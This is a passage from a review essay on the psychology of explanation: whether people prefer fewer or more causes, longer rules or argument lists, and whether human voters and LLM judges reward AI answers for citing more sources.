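Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, asked about these guesses separately. Participants compared an elf with one disease that can cause two symptoms and an elf with two diseases that can each cause one symptom. One group judged which elf they would be more likely to meet at random, and favoured the elf with one disease by 2.19 points on a scale from −5 to 5. Another group judged which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms, and favoured the elf with two diseases by 1.41 points.

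The researchers conclude that people take fewer causes as a sign that the causes are likely to be present in the first place (the explanation's prior probability), but more causes as a sign that they would, if present, produce everything that happened (its fit to the evidence). Fit matters less when causes always produce their effects, and people did favour the single cause more strongly in that case.

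Johnson and colleagues also compared explanations across different kinds of subject matter. The table combines two of their experiments. Negative scores indicate a preference for one cause, and positive scores indicate a preference for two. The last column comes from participants who read that the causes do not always produce their effects.

| Subject | Which causes are more likely to be present? | Which would better produce the effects? | Which is the likelier explanation? |
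|---|---|---|---|
| Physical systems | −1.11 | 0.10 | −2.15 |
| Living things | −0.90 | 0.29 | −2.15 |
| Artefacts | −0.75 | 0.75 | −1.81 |
| Social life | 0.08 | 1.00 | −1.22 |

People were more willing to accept two causes for social events, such as good teamwork in a volleyball team, than for physical ones, such as irregular ultraviolet waves. This fits the Reddit results, since the Reddit questions were about history, health, law and policy. But even for social events, people favoured the single cause overall. The opposing cues can therefore explain why the preference for fewer causes weakens. However, these experiments did not produce the preference for more causes that Zemla and colleagues found.

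The evidence about fit is also inconsistent. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, asked 233 adults how likely each explanation was to produce both symptoms. The average answers were 81 per cent for one disease and 66 per cent for two, the opposite of the earlier result. They reproduced both findings in a follow-up study and suggest that the two sets of scenarios implied different things about whether the causes act independently.

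Lim and Oppenheimer propose instead that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. They described a university having a great year and gave either one or three pieces of good news about it. They wrote similar scenarios about a company, a baseball team and an employee. The 286 participants expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex when there were three facts (5.59 on a nine-point scale) than when there was one (4.95). The researchers found the same pattern when people wrote explanations themselves or rated ones they were given.

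However, the number of facts mattered less than the subject. People expected a more complex explanation for one fact about the struggling baseball team (5.60) than for three facts about the university (4.93). Zemla and colleagues' data also count against a strict form of the idea, because most of their AB explanations had more causes than participants had said a good answer needed, yet none scored lower than A or B.

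Zemla et al. (2023) found in five experiments that people had a weaker preference for fewer causes when the explanations described how the causes worked. Lombrozo gave no such descriptions for the alien diseases, while the Reddit answers often explained how one thing led to another.

### Details that explain nothing

If people liked any additional material, they would also like explanations more when they include irrelevant facts. Bechlivanidis and colleagues tested this with news reports about a landslide and a poor strawberry harvest. One explanation of the landslide gave three causes in exact terms, including a slope of 37 degrees. Another gave the same causes in general terms, such as "steep slope". A third kept the exact terms and added three irrelevant facts, including that the plants on the hill were edible.

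Participants rated the exact explanations above the general ones, but irrelevant facts made no reliable difference. In another experiment, one explanation for a car accident was that the driver had drunk eight vodka shots and three gin and tonics. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the bar, lowered the average rating from 76 to 70 for 12 everyday stories like this one, but made no difference for 12 others. Blom and colleagues' participants similarly found some background facts useless.

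Exact details helped only when people understood them. Readers had to know that ethyl chloride burns easily to see why it would explain a warehouse fire. In a set of similar stories, people gave higher ratings to explanations that stated the relevant property in general terms, such as "a highly flammable material" (82.5 against 68.2).

### Fewer causes or less effort

The preference for one disease may not depend on the number of causes. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports that the preference disappeared when researchers made the description of the complex explanation easier to grasp, or after people had seen several similar problems, even though the number of causes stayed the same. The researchers suggest that people may prefer whichever explanation is easier to process, and two unfamiliar diseases take more effort to keep in mind than one.

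This research also conflicts with the accounts of Lombrozo and of Johnson and colleagues, who both hold that people think simple explanations are more likely before they consider the evidence. In the new studies, arithmetic mistakes biased people's estimates of these prior probabilities towards the complex explanation. If this result holds up, people's choices in the alien task are weaker evidence that they value simplicity, although the choices themselves are well established.

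Vrantsidis and Lombrozo identify another shortcut in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, based on three studies with 982 people. In one of their examples, an antique clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both faults, worn gears only the slowness, and a winding malfunction only the skipping. Suppose that each problem independently affects 80 per cent of such clocks. Then only 3.2 per cent of clocks will have misplaced spring-plugs alone, because the other two common problems would both have to be absent. Four times as many, 12.8 per cent, will have worn gears and a winding malfunction but no misplaced spring-plugs.

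People tended to ignore the absent causes, even when the explanations stated that they were absent, which can make the single cause look more likely when it isn't. The error shrank when the researchers gave people a reason to think about the absences, for example by making the absences necessary for the effect.

### From causes to evidence

We can learn little from the alien task about how much evidence people want. The diseases are possible causes, and the symptoms are the evidence for them. Lombrozo varied the number of diseases but always gave Treda two symptoms, so we can't tell from her results whether a diagnosis is more convincing when a doctor cites five symptoms instead of two.

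The conditions in the mushroom rules are also evidence, not causes. Adding a disease to an explanation adds another claim that might be false, while anyone holding the mushroom can check whether it has an extra property. Someone can therefore consistently prefer fewer causes for an event and mushroom rules with more conditions.

A list of features is harder to classify, because readers can take the features as causes of the model's output or as evidence that the output is right. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and an explanation method lists missed payments, high debt and a short employment history. If the list is faithful, these features helped cause the rejection. They are also evidence that the applicant may not repay the loan. A person who prefers a longer list may think that it describes the model more fully or that it makes a better case for the rejection. The psychology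 of causal explanation applies mainly to the preference for a fuller description.

The Reddit experiments are a closer match than the alien disease experiments for readers who want to know what caused the output. The features on a list usually add to one another instead of competing, and most readers can't check whether the model used them. If people want enough causes to make an event seem inevitable, a longer list should make the model's output seem less arbitrary. Readers might also accept a feature that the model never used, as Zemla and colleagues' participants seem to have accepted the falling death rate. These predictions are based on explanations of social and historical events, and none of these researchers tested them on a model.

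The findings on irrelevant detail may apply less well to model explanations. Bechlivanidis and colleagues' participants could tell that edible plants don't cause landslides, and said so when asked. But an applicant who sees "time at current address" on the bank's list can't tell whether it affected the decision, so they could mistake an irrelevant feature for another cause.

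## Why might a longer list seem stronger?

An applicant who can't tell which features affected a bank's decision can still see how many the explanation lists. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why a long list might convince such a reader, and several why it might put them off. Most of their experiments concern campus policies, advertisements and invented people, so each reason should be checked against how people responded to rules and other model explanations.

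Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, take twenty biases from psychology and suggest how each could affect someone reading a learned rule. They apply findings from other settings and don't test them on models. They found almost no research on these biases in machine learning apart from the crowdsourcing experiments with rules, which two of them had helped to run.

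### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

In the best-known experiment on the number of arguments, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave undergraduates an editorial in favour of comprehensive exams for final-year students. They varied whether the editorial contained three or nine arguments, whether the arguments were strong or weak, and whether the students had a high or low personal stake in the policy (Catapano, 2023, *15 reasons you should read this article!*). According to *Top 10 reasons*, one strong argument was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams. A weak one was that requiring the exams of graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

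Students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students with a lot at stake were more persuaded by nine strong arguments than by three strong ones, but less persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three weak ones.

Petty and Cacioppo explain this pattern in their 1986 chapter *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. People who are willing and able to assess the arguments take the "central route", and their response depends on what they think of each argument. Everyone else takes the "peripheral route" and relies on simple cues, such as how attractive the speaker is or how many arguments there are. In one of the chapter's examples, a cigarette advertisement lists 20 reasons why a brand is best. Teenagers who don't smoke have no reason to study the list, but may briefly think better of the brand because the list is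 long.

People with a lot at stake may still use this shortcut. Petty and Cacioppo expect motivated people to fall back on cues when they can't assess the arguments. The loan applicant is in this position because they care about the decision but can't check how the model reached it.

People may count reasons out of a habit that usually works. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may have learned from experience that strong messages tend to be longer and more detailed, and so come to treat length as a sign of strength. This rule would mislead them only when someone had padded the message.

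Pelham and colleagues (1994) describe a more general habit called the numerosity heuristic, in which people judge an amount by the number of pieces without fully allowing for the size of each piece. Kliegr and colleagues suggest that people reading a rule may similarly treat all its conditions as equally important, even if one is far more informative than the rest. Their evidence is a study in which people ate more when the individual portions were larger, as if they were tracking the number of portions rather than the amount of food.

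If a longer list seems stronger to readers, a designer could make a case look stronger by splitting one highlighted sentence into several phrases. However, the practitioners surveyed by Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not reliably prefer the smaller pieces.

Not all persuasion experiments suggest that people count arguments. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) compared messages with two and six arguments. Six arguments changed opinions more than two did among participants who expected to discuss the topic later. Participants who expected to discuss something else were more influenced by a likeable speaker, but the number of arguments made no difference to them. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared three and nine arguments of moderate quality and found no significant overall effect of number.

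Another reason weak arguments backfired in the 1984 experiment is how the researchers defined "weak". *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) explains that they classed a message as weak if it provoked mostly unfavourable thoughts in people who had been told to think about it. Nine such arguments will naturally put off a careful reader more than three. Items in a model explanation are seldom so bad. For example, a short time at the current address may be a poor reason to refuse someone a loan, but it isn't an absurd one.

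In *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness*, Pozharliev, De Angelis and Cascio Rizzo (2025) analysed thousands of company posts on Twitter and ran four experiments with made-up Instagram posts. Listing more product attributes increased engagement and intention to buy for practical products, but not for products bought mainly for pleasure. They argue that the extra arguments reduce uncertainty about buying a practical product online. They also say that people scrutinise arguments less when judging products bought for pleasure, so a simple counting shortcut should have had its strongest effect there.

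Counting explains only some of the findings on rules. The crowdworkers in the study by Fürnkranz and colleagues had no stake in the answers, so if they were counting, they should have favoured longer rules in all four domains, but they favoured them only for mushrooms and cities. Perhaps they counted only the conditions that seemed relevant, which would explain why length had no effect for the odd traffic rules. The researchers didn't test this.

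Kliegr and colleagues also suggest that people may want more information even when it is useless. In a study by Baron and colleagues, people judged a medical test worth doing even though no result could have changed which disease the doctor should treat. But asking for information is different from preferring an explanation that already contains it, and Kliegr and colleagues call the extension to rules a conjecture. Many participants in Blom and colleagues' study complained about repetition and useless background facts, which is evidence against a strong version of that conjecture.

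### Linda and the conjunction fallacy

Some added items may convince people because they fit a mental picture. The standard example is Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Kliegr and colleagues report that 85 per cent chose the second.

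This answer breaks a basic rule of probability. A conjunction, which is a claim that two things are both true, can never be more probable than either of them:

P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

If 50 out of every 1,000 women like Linda are bank tellers, the feminist bank tellers are among those 50, so there can't be more than 50 of them.

The usual explanation is the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it matches their idea of a typical case. Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a typical bank teller. If people judge lists of reasons the same way, an extra item should make a list seem stronger when it fits their picture of the conclusion, whether or not it adds any support.

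Psychologists disagree about how much of the Linda result is an error in reasoning. Hertwig and colleagues argue that many people understand "and" differently from the experimenters. In their experiments, about half of the participants found the word ambiguous and asked what it meant. When participants shaded diagrams to show how they understood it, about a quarter marked everyone who was a bank teller, a feminist or both. On that reading, the second option is more probable. But if only a quarter of people read it that way, the misreading can't account for an error rate of 85 per cent. Other researchers have also criticised this explanation.

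The error is common but can be reduced. In one study, paying people for correct answers cut the error rate from 58 to 33 per cent. In another, neither money nor feedback helped unless the researchers also simplified the problem. Training in logic reduces the error without eliminating it, and stating the problem in numbers of people instead of probabilities can reduce or even eliminate it.

The Linda problem is only a loose parallel for rules, because its extra detail is part of the claim people judge, while a rule's extra condition is part of the evidence. Suppose one rule classes mushrooms with a foul smell as poisonous, and another requires both a foul smell and a white veil. The second rule can't cover more mushrooms than the first, but a larger share of those it covers may be poisonous. So someone who finds the longer rule more reliable hasn't necessarily made a mistake. They would be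 mistaken to think it covers more mushrooms, as people do if they misread "and". That misreading seemed to explain part of the preference for longer rules in the second experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues.

The conjunction rule applies more directly when a list describes what a separate model did. "The model relied on missed payments and high debt" can't be more probable than "the model relied on missed payments". But readers may take the shorter list to mean that the model relied on missed payments alone. The two lists would then be incompatible, and the longer one could well be more probable.

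Kliegr and colleagues suggest another way a mental picture could favour long rules. The rule "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to identify an elephant, but a description of elephants would also mention that they are heavy, large and grey, with big ears and tusks. People often confuse the probability of a conclusion given the evidence with the probability of the evidence given the conclusion. Someone who does this may prefer a rule that lists all these typical features, although "grey" doesn't help distinguish an elephant from a rhinoceros.

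This could apply to the mushroom rules, because the algorithm's inverted scoring formula favoured conditions shared by most of the correct cases. The idea also predicts no advantage for conditions that don't form a recognisable picture, such as a country's language and the year it was established. The results are consistent with both predictions, but no separate experiment tested them. Also, a worker who knows little about mushrooms may have no clear picture of a poisonous one.

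### Strong evidence from small samples

Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguish the strength of evidence from its weight. A glowing reference is strong evidence that a candidate will be good at a job, but it has little weight if the writer barely knows the candidate. Kliegr and colleagues report that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight, and that they are most overconfident when strong evidence has little weight.

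Sample size is one kind of weight. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60 per cent of the babies born were boys. The answer is the small hospital, because percentages vary more with fewer births. Only 22 per cent of participants chose it, and most thought the hospitals would be about the same.

Kliegr and colleagues apply this to two film rules. The first is right 80 per cent of the time and is based on 10 per cent of the films in the data. The second is right 90 per cent of the time but is based on 1 per cent. With 1,000 films, that is roughly 80 correct predictions out of 100 for the first and nine out of ten for the second. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 71 to 87 per cent for the first rule and from about 60 to 98 per cent for the second. The data therefore don't show that the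 second rule is more accurate, but someone who ignores the sample size will prefer it.

Longer rules tend to have higher percentages and smaller samples, so people who neglect sample size will tend to favour them. This fits the third experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues, in which workers responded to a rule's accuracy but not to its sample size. It can't explain the preference for longer rules in the first experiment, where workers saw neither figure.

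When lists come without accuracy figures, neglect of sample size may even lead people to undervalue a longer one. Four independent witnesses are a larger sample than one, so a person who pays too little attention to sample size should be less impressed by the three extra witnesses than they ought to be. This bias can favour longer rules through the accuracy figures printed beside them, but it gives no general reason to expect people to overvalue a longer list.

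### Adding and averaging

If people judge a list by counting its items, each added item makes the list seem stronger. But they may instead form an average impression, in which case a weak item lowers the value of the whole list. Suppose a loan applicant rates how well each of the bank's reasons justifies the rejection, from 0 to 10. Missed payments get 9 and high debt gets 7. If the bank then adds the applicant's time at their current address, which gets 2, the average falls from 8 to 6.

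| Reasons listed | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments (9), high debt (7) | 16 | 8 |
| Missed payments (9), high debt (7), time at address (2) | 18 | 6 |

An applicant who adds up the strength of the reasons will find the longer list more convincing, and one who averages them will find it less convincing, even though both rate each reason the same. If applicants average, the number of reasons also shouldn't matter when all are equally strong, since four reasons rated 8 have the same average as two rated 8.

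Adding weak information to strong information can make the whole less persuasive, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) describe a related problem, the presenter's paradox. People presenting an offer or an argument tend to include every favourable detail, as if the audience will add them up, but audiences tend to average them. If the same is true of model explanations, designers could weaken them by listing every feature that counted towards an output.

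In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch tested both patterns in four experiments. In each, people read a case for a project or service. The case gave one strong argument, either alone or after three or four weaker ones. For example, the strong argument for renovating a swimming pool was that new heating would greatly reduce air pollution and energy use. One weaker argument was that the renovation would remove scratches from the tiles. Participants rated the proposal on a five-point scale, and the researchers also measured how strong people found the arguments.

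| Topic | Strength of the added arguments (1–5) | Attitude with the strong argument alone | Attitude with the added arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre | 3.1 to 3.3 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Railway line | 2.5 to 3.2 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Swimming pool | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Health check, weak additions | 1.5 to 1.8 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Health check, moderate additions | 3.2 to 3.5 | 3.56 | 4.07 |

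Adding moderately strong arguments helped, while adding clearly weak ones hurt. The researchers had intended the arguments added for the cultural centre to be weak, and concluded only afterwards that they had been too strong. The health-check experiment is better evidence because the researchers used other students' ratings to choose weak and moderate arguments in advance, and compared the two kinds directly. The groups were small, with 36 to 62 people each, and the weaker arguments always came first, so a different order could change the pattern.

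Neither adding nor averaging explains all of these results. If people added, even the weak arguments should have helped, and if they averaged, even the moderate ones should have hurt. People may instead include their initial opinion in the average. Suppose the loan applicant initially thinks the rejection is unjustified and rates it 2 out of 10. Averaging this with the ratings of the first two reasons gives 6. A third reason rated 7 would raise the average to 6.25, while one rated 2 would lower it to 5. However, this doesn't easily explain the health-check results, because the moderate arguments were rated lower than the attitude they improved. This comparison is rough because arguments and attitudes were rated on different scales.

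The experiments also conflict with a simple reading of Petty and Cacioppo's result. Obermaier and Koch chose topics in which people had little at stake, yet weak arguments still did harm. The results may differ because Petty and Cacioppo's students saw arguments that were all strong or all weak. Adding six weak arguments to three equally weak ones leaves the average unchanged. Lists of features usually mix strong and weak evidence, so they more closely resemble the newer experiments.

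A longer description can seem better if people average the probabilities of its parts. Kliegr and colleagues describe averaging as an alternative explanation of the Linda problem. If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Linda is a bank teller and an 80 per cent chance that she is a feminist, averaging gives 45 per cent for the two together, well above the 10 per cent for bank teller alone. In one study they cite, simple averaging accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation in people's judgements of conjunctions.

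The results on rules give mixed support for averaging. People tended to favour the rule with the higher average relevance when the rules were about cities, but not when they were about mushrooms.

### Weak evidence that backfires

Besides diluting a strong item, a weak item that slightly favours a conclusion can make people think the conclusion is less likely than if they had received no evidence. Kliegr and colleagues describe this as the weak evidence effect. In an experiment by Martire and colleagues, people who saw forensic evidence that weakly supported a defendant's guilt became less inclined to believe the defendant was guilty. Fernbach and colleagues (2011) suggest that people focus on the weak evidence and forget other, better reasons for the same conclusion. For example, someone who hears that a suspect owns a common brand of shoe might conclude that the police have no better evidence.

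For rules, the effect predicts that a strong condition will be more convincing alone than with a weak one added. This depends on readers recognising that the added condition is weak, and Kliegr and colleagues assume an analyst who knows how well each condition predicts the outcome. Most of the crowdworkers couldn't have known whether a single ring is strong or weak evidence about a mushroom, which may be why the extra conditions didn't count against the longer rules.

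The effect is more likely to appear in feature lists that show a score beside each item, because the scores make the weak items obvious. The only evidence so far is informal and suggests the opposite. Doctors liked Kononenko's table of 15 weighted entries, even though one entry had a weight of zero. They may have read the table as a complete account of the patient rather than an attempt to convince them, in which case a small weight was useful information.

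### When many reasons look like a sales pitch

People may also ask why someone is giving them so many reasons. Shu and Carlson (2014) found that adding positive claims makes a message more persuasive, up to three claims. Beyond three, additional claims make people sceptical if they know that the source wants to persuade them.

Three experiments by Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala measured both the benefit and the drawback of extra arguments. In the first, 369 people saw an Instagram post that gave three or nine arguments for a brand of iced coffee. Those who saw nine arguments thought the person who posted them was more of an expert but also more biased. They liked the brand slightly more, but were no more interested in trying it. In the second, 374 people read one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer. Ten reviews again made the reviewer seem more expert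 and more biased, and had no overall effect on what people thought of the restaurant.

The third experiment tested every number of reviews from one to ten, with 969 participants. The reviewer already seemed more expert and more biased with two reviews than with one, and the two impressions again cancelled out. This was probably because 84 per cent of participants expected a reviewer to write only one review of a restaurant. On average, they said about three would be too many. The threshold may therefore depend on what people are used to, so three is unlikely to be a universal limit. It is also much more unusual for one person to write ten reviews of a restaurant than to give ten reasons in one review.

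*Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (Bergman, Hussein, Catapano and colleagues, 2025) reports the same conflict between perceived expertise and perceived intent to persuade. The researchers found that giving many arguments can have a clear positive effect when people care most about expertise, but a clear negative effect when they care most that the source isn't trying to persuade them.

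More arguments can also persuade people when everyone knows that the source is partisan. In a study that Catapano describes, people imagined that they were jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from each side. The defendant seemed guiltier when the prosecution gave more arguments, and less guilty when the defence did. Jurors expect lawyers to argue at length, so seven arguments may not have seemed excessive. The Institute for Public Relations' *What effect does the number of counterarguments have on reducing misperceptions* summarises a study by Ecker and colleagues, in which people were more likely to give up a false belief when they read more arguments against it, if the arguments were relevant.

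Suspicion probably explains little about the rule experiments, where workers compared two rules and neither had an obvious author with something to gain. It could matter more when a bank defends a refusal or a company's AI system defends its own advice. Winikoff's participants trusted the pancake robot and the drone less after full explanations than after short contrastive ones, as we would expect if long explanations made people suspicious. But the full explanations also took more effort to read and included details people hadn't asked about, and Winikoff didn't ask participants whether the systems seemed to be trying too hard to persuade them.

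## Do people reward AI answers for citing more sources?

Votes on websites where people compare AI answers are the largest source of data on whether people reward answers for listing more supporting items. These websites have collected tens of thousands of votes, and some show answers with citations. Fürnkranz and colleagues based their main result about rules on about a thousand judgements.

However, citations only support an answer's claims about the world, and don't explain how the model produced the answer. If a chatbot gives the distance to the moon and links to a NASA page, the page can confirm the figure but can't show that the model got it from there.

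The comparison is still useful because citations, like listed features, are easier to count than to check. Citations also have an advantage for researchers, who can add or remove them without rewording the answer, whereas removing a condition from a rule changes the rule.

### Votes on answers from web search

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes for *Search Arena* over seven weeks in spring 2025. Users asked their own questions and saw answers from two unnamed models that could search the web. They could click the citations, and they voted for one answer, a tie or neither. The site had 11,650 users in 136 countries.

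The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate each AI model's strength, *s*, from the votes. They added a term for the difference in citations between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βd))

Here *d* is the rescaled difference in citations, so one unit is not one citation. The coefficient β measures how strongly this difference is associated with winning. For citations, β was 0.209, so if two models are equally strong and *d* is 1, the answer with more citations is expected to win 55 per cent of the time. β was larger for length, at 0.334, which corresponds to 58 per cent.

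The preference for answers with more citations was strongest when users asked for an analysis and was not significant when they asked for practical guidance. Miroyan and colleagues describe these results as correlations, and they could have other causes. Users may have preferred longer answers, which have more room for citations, or answers that drew on a better search. One model won 63.9 per cent of its comparisons when set to retrieve more material from the web and 57.6 per cent at the medium setting. The version that retrieved more also cited more sources, but users may have been responding to better content.

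More surprisingly, irrelevant citations were associated with winning about as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to split the answers in about 780 conversations into claims and match each claim with its citations. Gemini then compared each claim with the text of the cited page and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. People checked some of the labels.

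Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users. The result fits that conclusion, but it doesn't show that people accept links they know to be irrelevant. Gemini had no label for partial support, and the "irrelevant" group included loosely related pages and claims that went slightly beyond their source. Voters would have had to read the page carefully to notice such problems. The researchers also counted pairs of claims and citations, so answers with more claims tended to have more pairs of every kind. Users who liked detailed answers could have produced both coefficients without looking at any links.

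### One citation or five

An experiment can avoid these problems by assigning the number of citations at random. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it.

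The researchers added citations after the answers had been written. They entered each answer into Google and attached a link to the top result or links to the top five. For some participants, they replaced these links with random ones from other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both groups with citations differed significantly from the group without, but not from each other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one citation raises trust, but it doesn't show that four more raise it further. The extra four could still have a small benefit, since a true gain of 0.2 points would also fit the data. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes the averages look more precise than they are.

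After adjusting for participants' age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues found that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, and only 0.13 points higher than with no citations. That last difference is small enough to be due to chance, although the researchers say that even random citations increased trust.

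Participants rarely checked the citations. They moved the mouse over a citation for 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, or about 10 per cent. Among participants shown answers with five citations, 59 out of 101 did so at least once, compared with 24 out of 96 among those shown answers with one. Some of this difference may be accidental, because the mouse is more likely to pass over a citation by chance when there are five.

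People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. When those citations were random, average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing an irrelevant address may have removed the benefit of the citation or, as Ding and colleagues think more likely, people may have checked because they already doubted the answer. They also found that people who had come across a random citation did not trust the chatbot less on later questions.

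### When the voters are researchers

SciArena is a voting site like Search Arena, but for questions about scientific literature. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers with at least two peer-reviewed publications each and gave them an hour of training. Both models in a comparison received the same passages from scientific papers, and the site converted their answers to plain text in a standard format.

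The researchers used the same kind of statistical model as Search Arena, and another language model, o4-mini, to label the citations.

| What the answer has more of | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (including contradicting ones) |
| Text | 0.334 | 0.141 |

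A coefficient of 0.039 would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50 to only 51 per cent. SciArena's voters also favoured answers whose citations supported their claims and marked down those whose citations did not.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. In each, both answers had citations and the voter chose a winner. They also analysed 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions, in which 31 PhD-level annotators compared answers from two models.

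Their main innovation was to separate the number of citations from their variety. They measured variety with the Shannon index:

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In this formula, *pᵢ* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites five papers once each scores 2.32. With ten citations, it still scores 2.32 if it cites each paper twice, but only 1.77 if it cites one paper six times and the other four once each.

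The researchers estimated how each property was related to an answer's chance of winning, holding the others constant, including the answers' length and how much of their content was unique. In SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in variety raised that chance by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase for the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. In ResearchQA, the corresponding changes were +11.7 points for variety and −6.5 for the number of citations.

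Hou and colleagues summarise this as a preference for more diverse but fewer citations. In SciArena, the evidence for preferring fewer citations is strong, with a 95 per cent interval of −5.3 to −1.8 points, but the preference for variety is less certain, with an interval of 0.1 to 3.5. The ResearchQA results are in the same direction for both, but the sample is small and the interval for the number of citations only just excludes zero. All of these results are correlations.

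### How LLM judges vote

Developers often use language models instead of people to compare answers. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four of these LLM judges. Three were general-purpose models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen), and the fourth, Skywork, was trained specifically to judge answers. The human annotators could look at the cited sources, but the LLM judges saw only the answers.

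The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Judge | More varied sources (SciArena) | More citations (SciArena) | More varied sources (ResearchQA) | More citations (ResearchQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | +11.7 | −6.5 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +7.8 | +0.7 (n.s.) |
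| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +8.8 | +1.5 (n.s.) |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +4.4 (n.s.) | −0.7 (n.s.) |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | +0.3 (n.s.) | −2.3 (n.s.) |

On SciArena, all four judges favoured varied sources more strongly than people did. Skywork strongly preferred fewer citations, Llama weakly preferred fewer, and Gemma and Qwen had no clear preference. Llama, Gemma and Qwen also favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points, while people and Skywork showed no reliable preference for length.

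In ResearchQA, some answers had in-text citations that didn't match the reference list. People penalised these mismatches by about 10 points, but none of the LLM judges reliably did.

When the researchers put wrong years or scrambled titles in an answer's references, the judges were 6 to 20 points less likely to choose that answer, even though its text had not changed. Swapping the web addresses between references had a smaller effect of 2 to 4 points, which was significant for only two judges. All four judges reacted more strongly to wrong years in the past than to years in the future, even though future years are obviously impossible. The judges clearly respond to how references look, but these tests don't show how much a reference's validity affects their choices. All four are models from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently.

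### Whether people read the evidence

If people rarely check citations, it may be because checking means leaving the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier in *Show me the evidence*, which asked 208 crowdworkers to assess eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict and a confidence percentage. Participants could click to open each of two evidence documents beside the verdict. They then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

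About 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies with links to outside websites, between 10 and 28 per cent clicked the links. Participants said they used the evidence in 68 per cent of their decisions, more than any other information.

Two thirds of the participants also saw a written explanation from the AI system. Of these, 55 to 57 per cent opened every document, compared with 83 per cent of those without an explanation. Some people therefore seem to have treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence.

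Participants followed the AI system's advice 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment couldn't measure how much it helped. Participants also had more reason to read the evidence than someone asking a chatbot a casual question, because they had to decide whether a verdict was ready to publish. The number of documents was always two, so the study didn't test whether more evidence is more convincing.

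The study shows that people look for shortcuts even when they read the documents. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. One said they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing in the documents showed where the numbers came from.

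Other recent studies suggest that citations can reassure people who don't read them, though the effect may not last. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check the citations. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 5,151 people to test labels that showed an answer's sources or the AI's confidence. The labels had a small effect on first impressions, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Neither study was designed to measure the effect of adding more citations.

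People also care which claims have a citation. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. People chose sentences about medicine over each of the seven other types in 57 to 76 per cent of comparisons. Readers with these priorities may prefer one citation on a medical claim to several on claims that nobody doubts.

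### Why the results disagree

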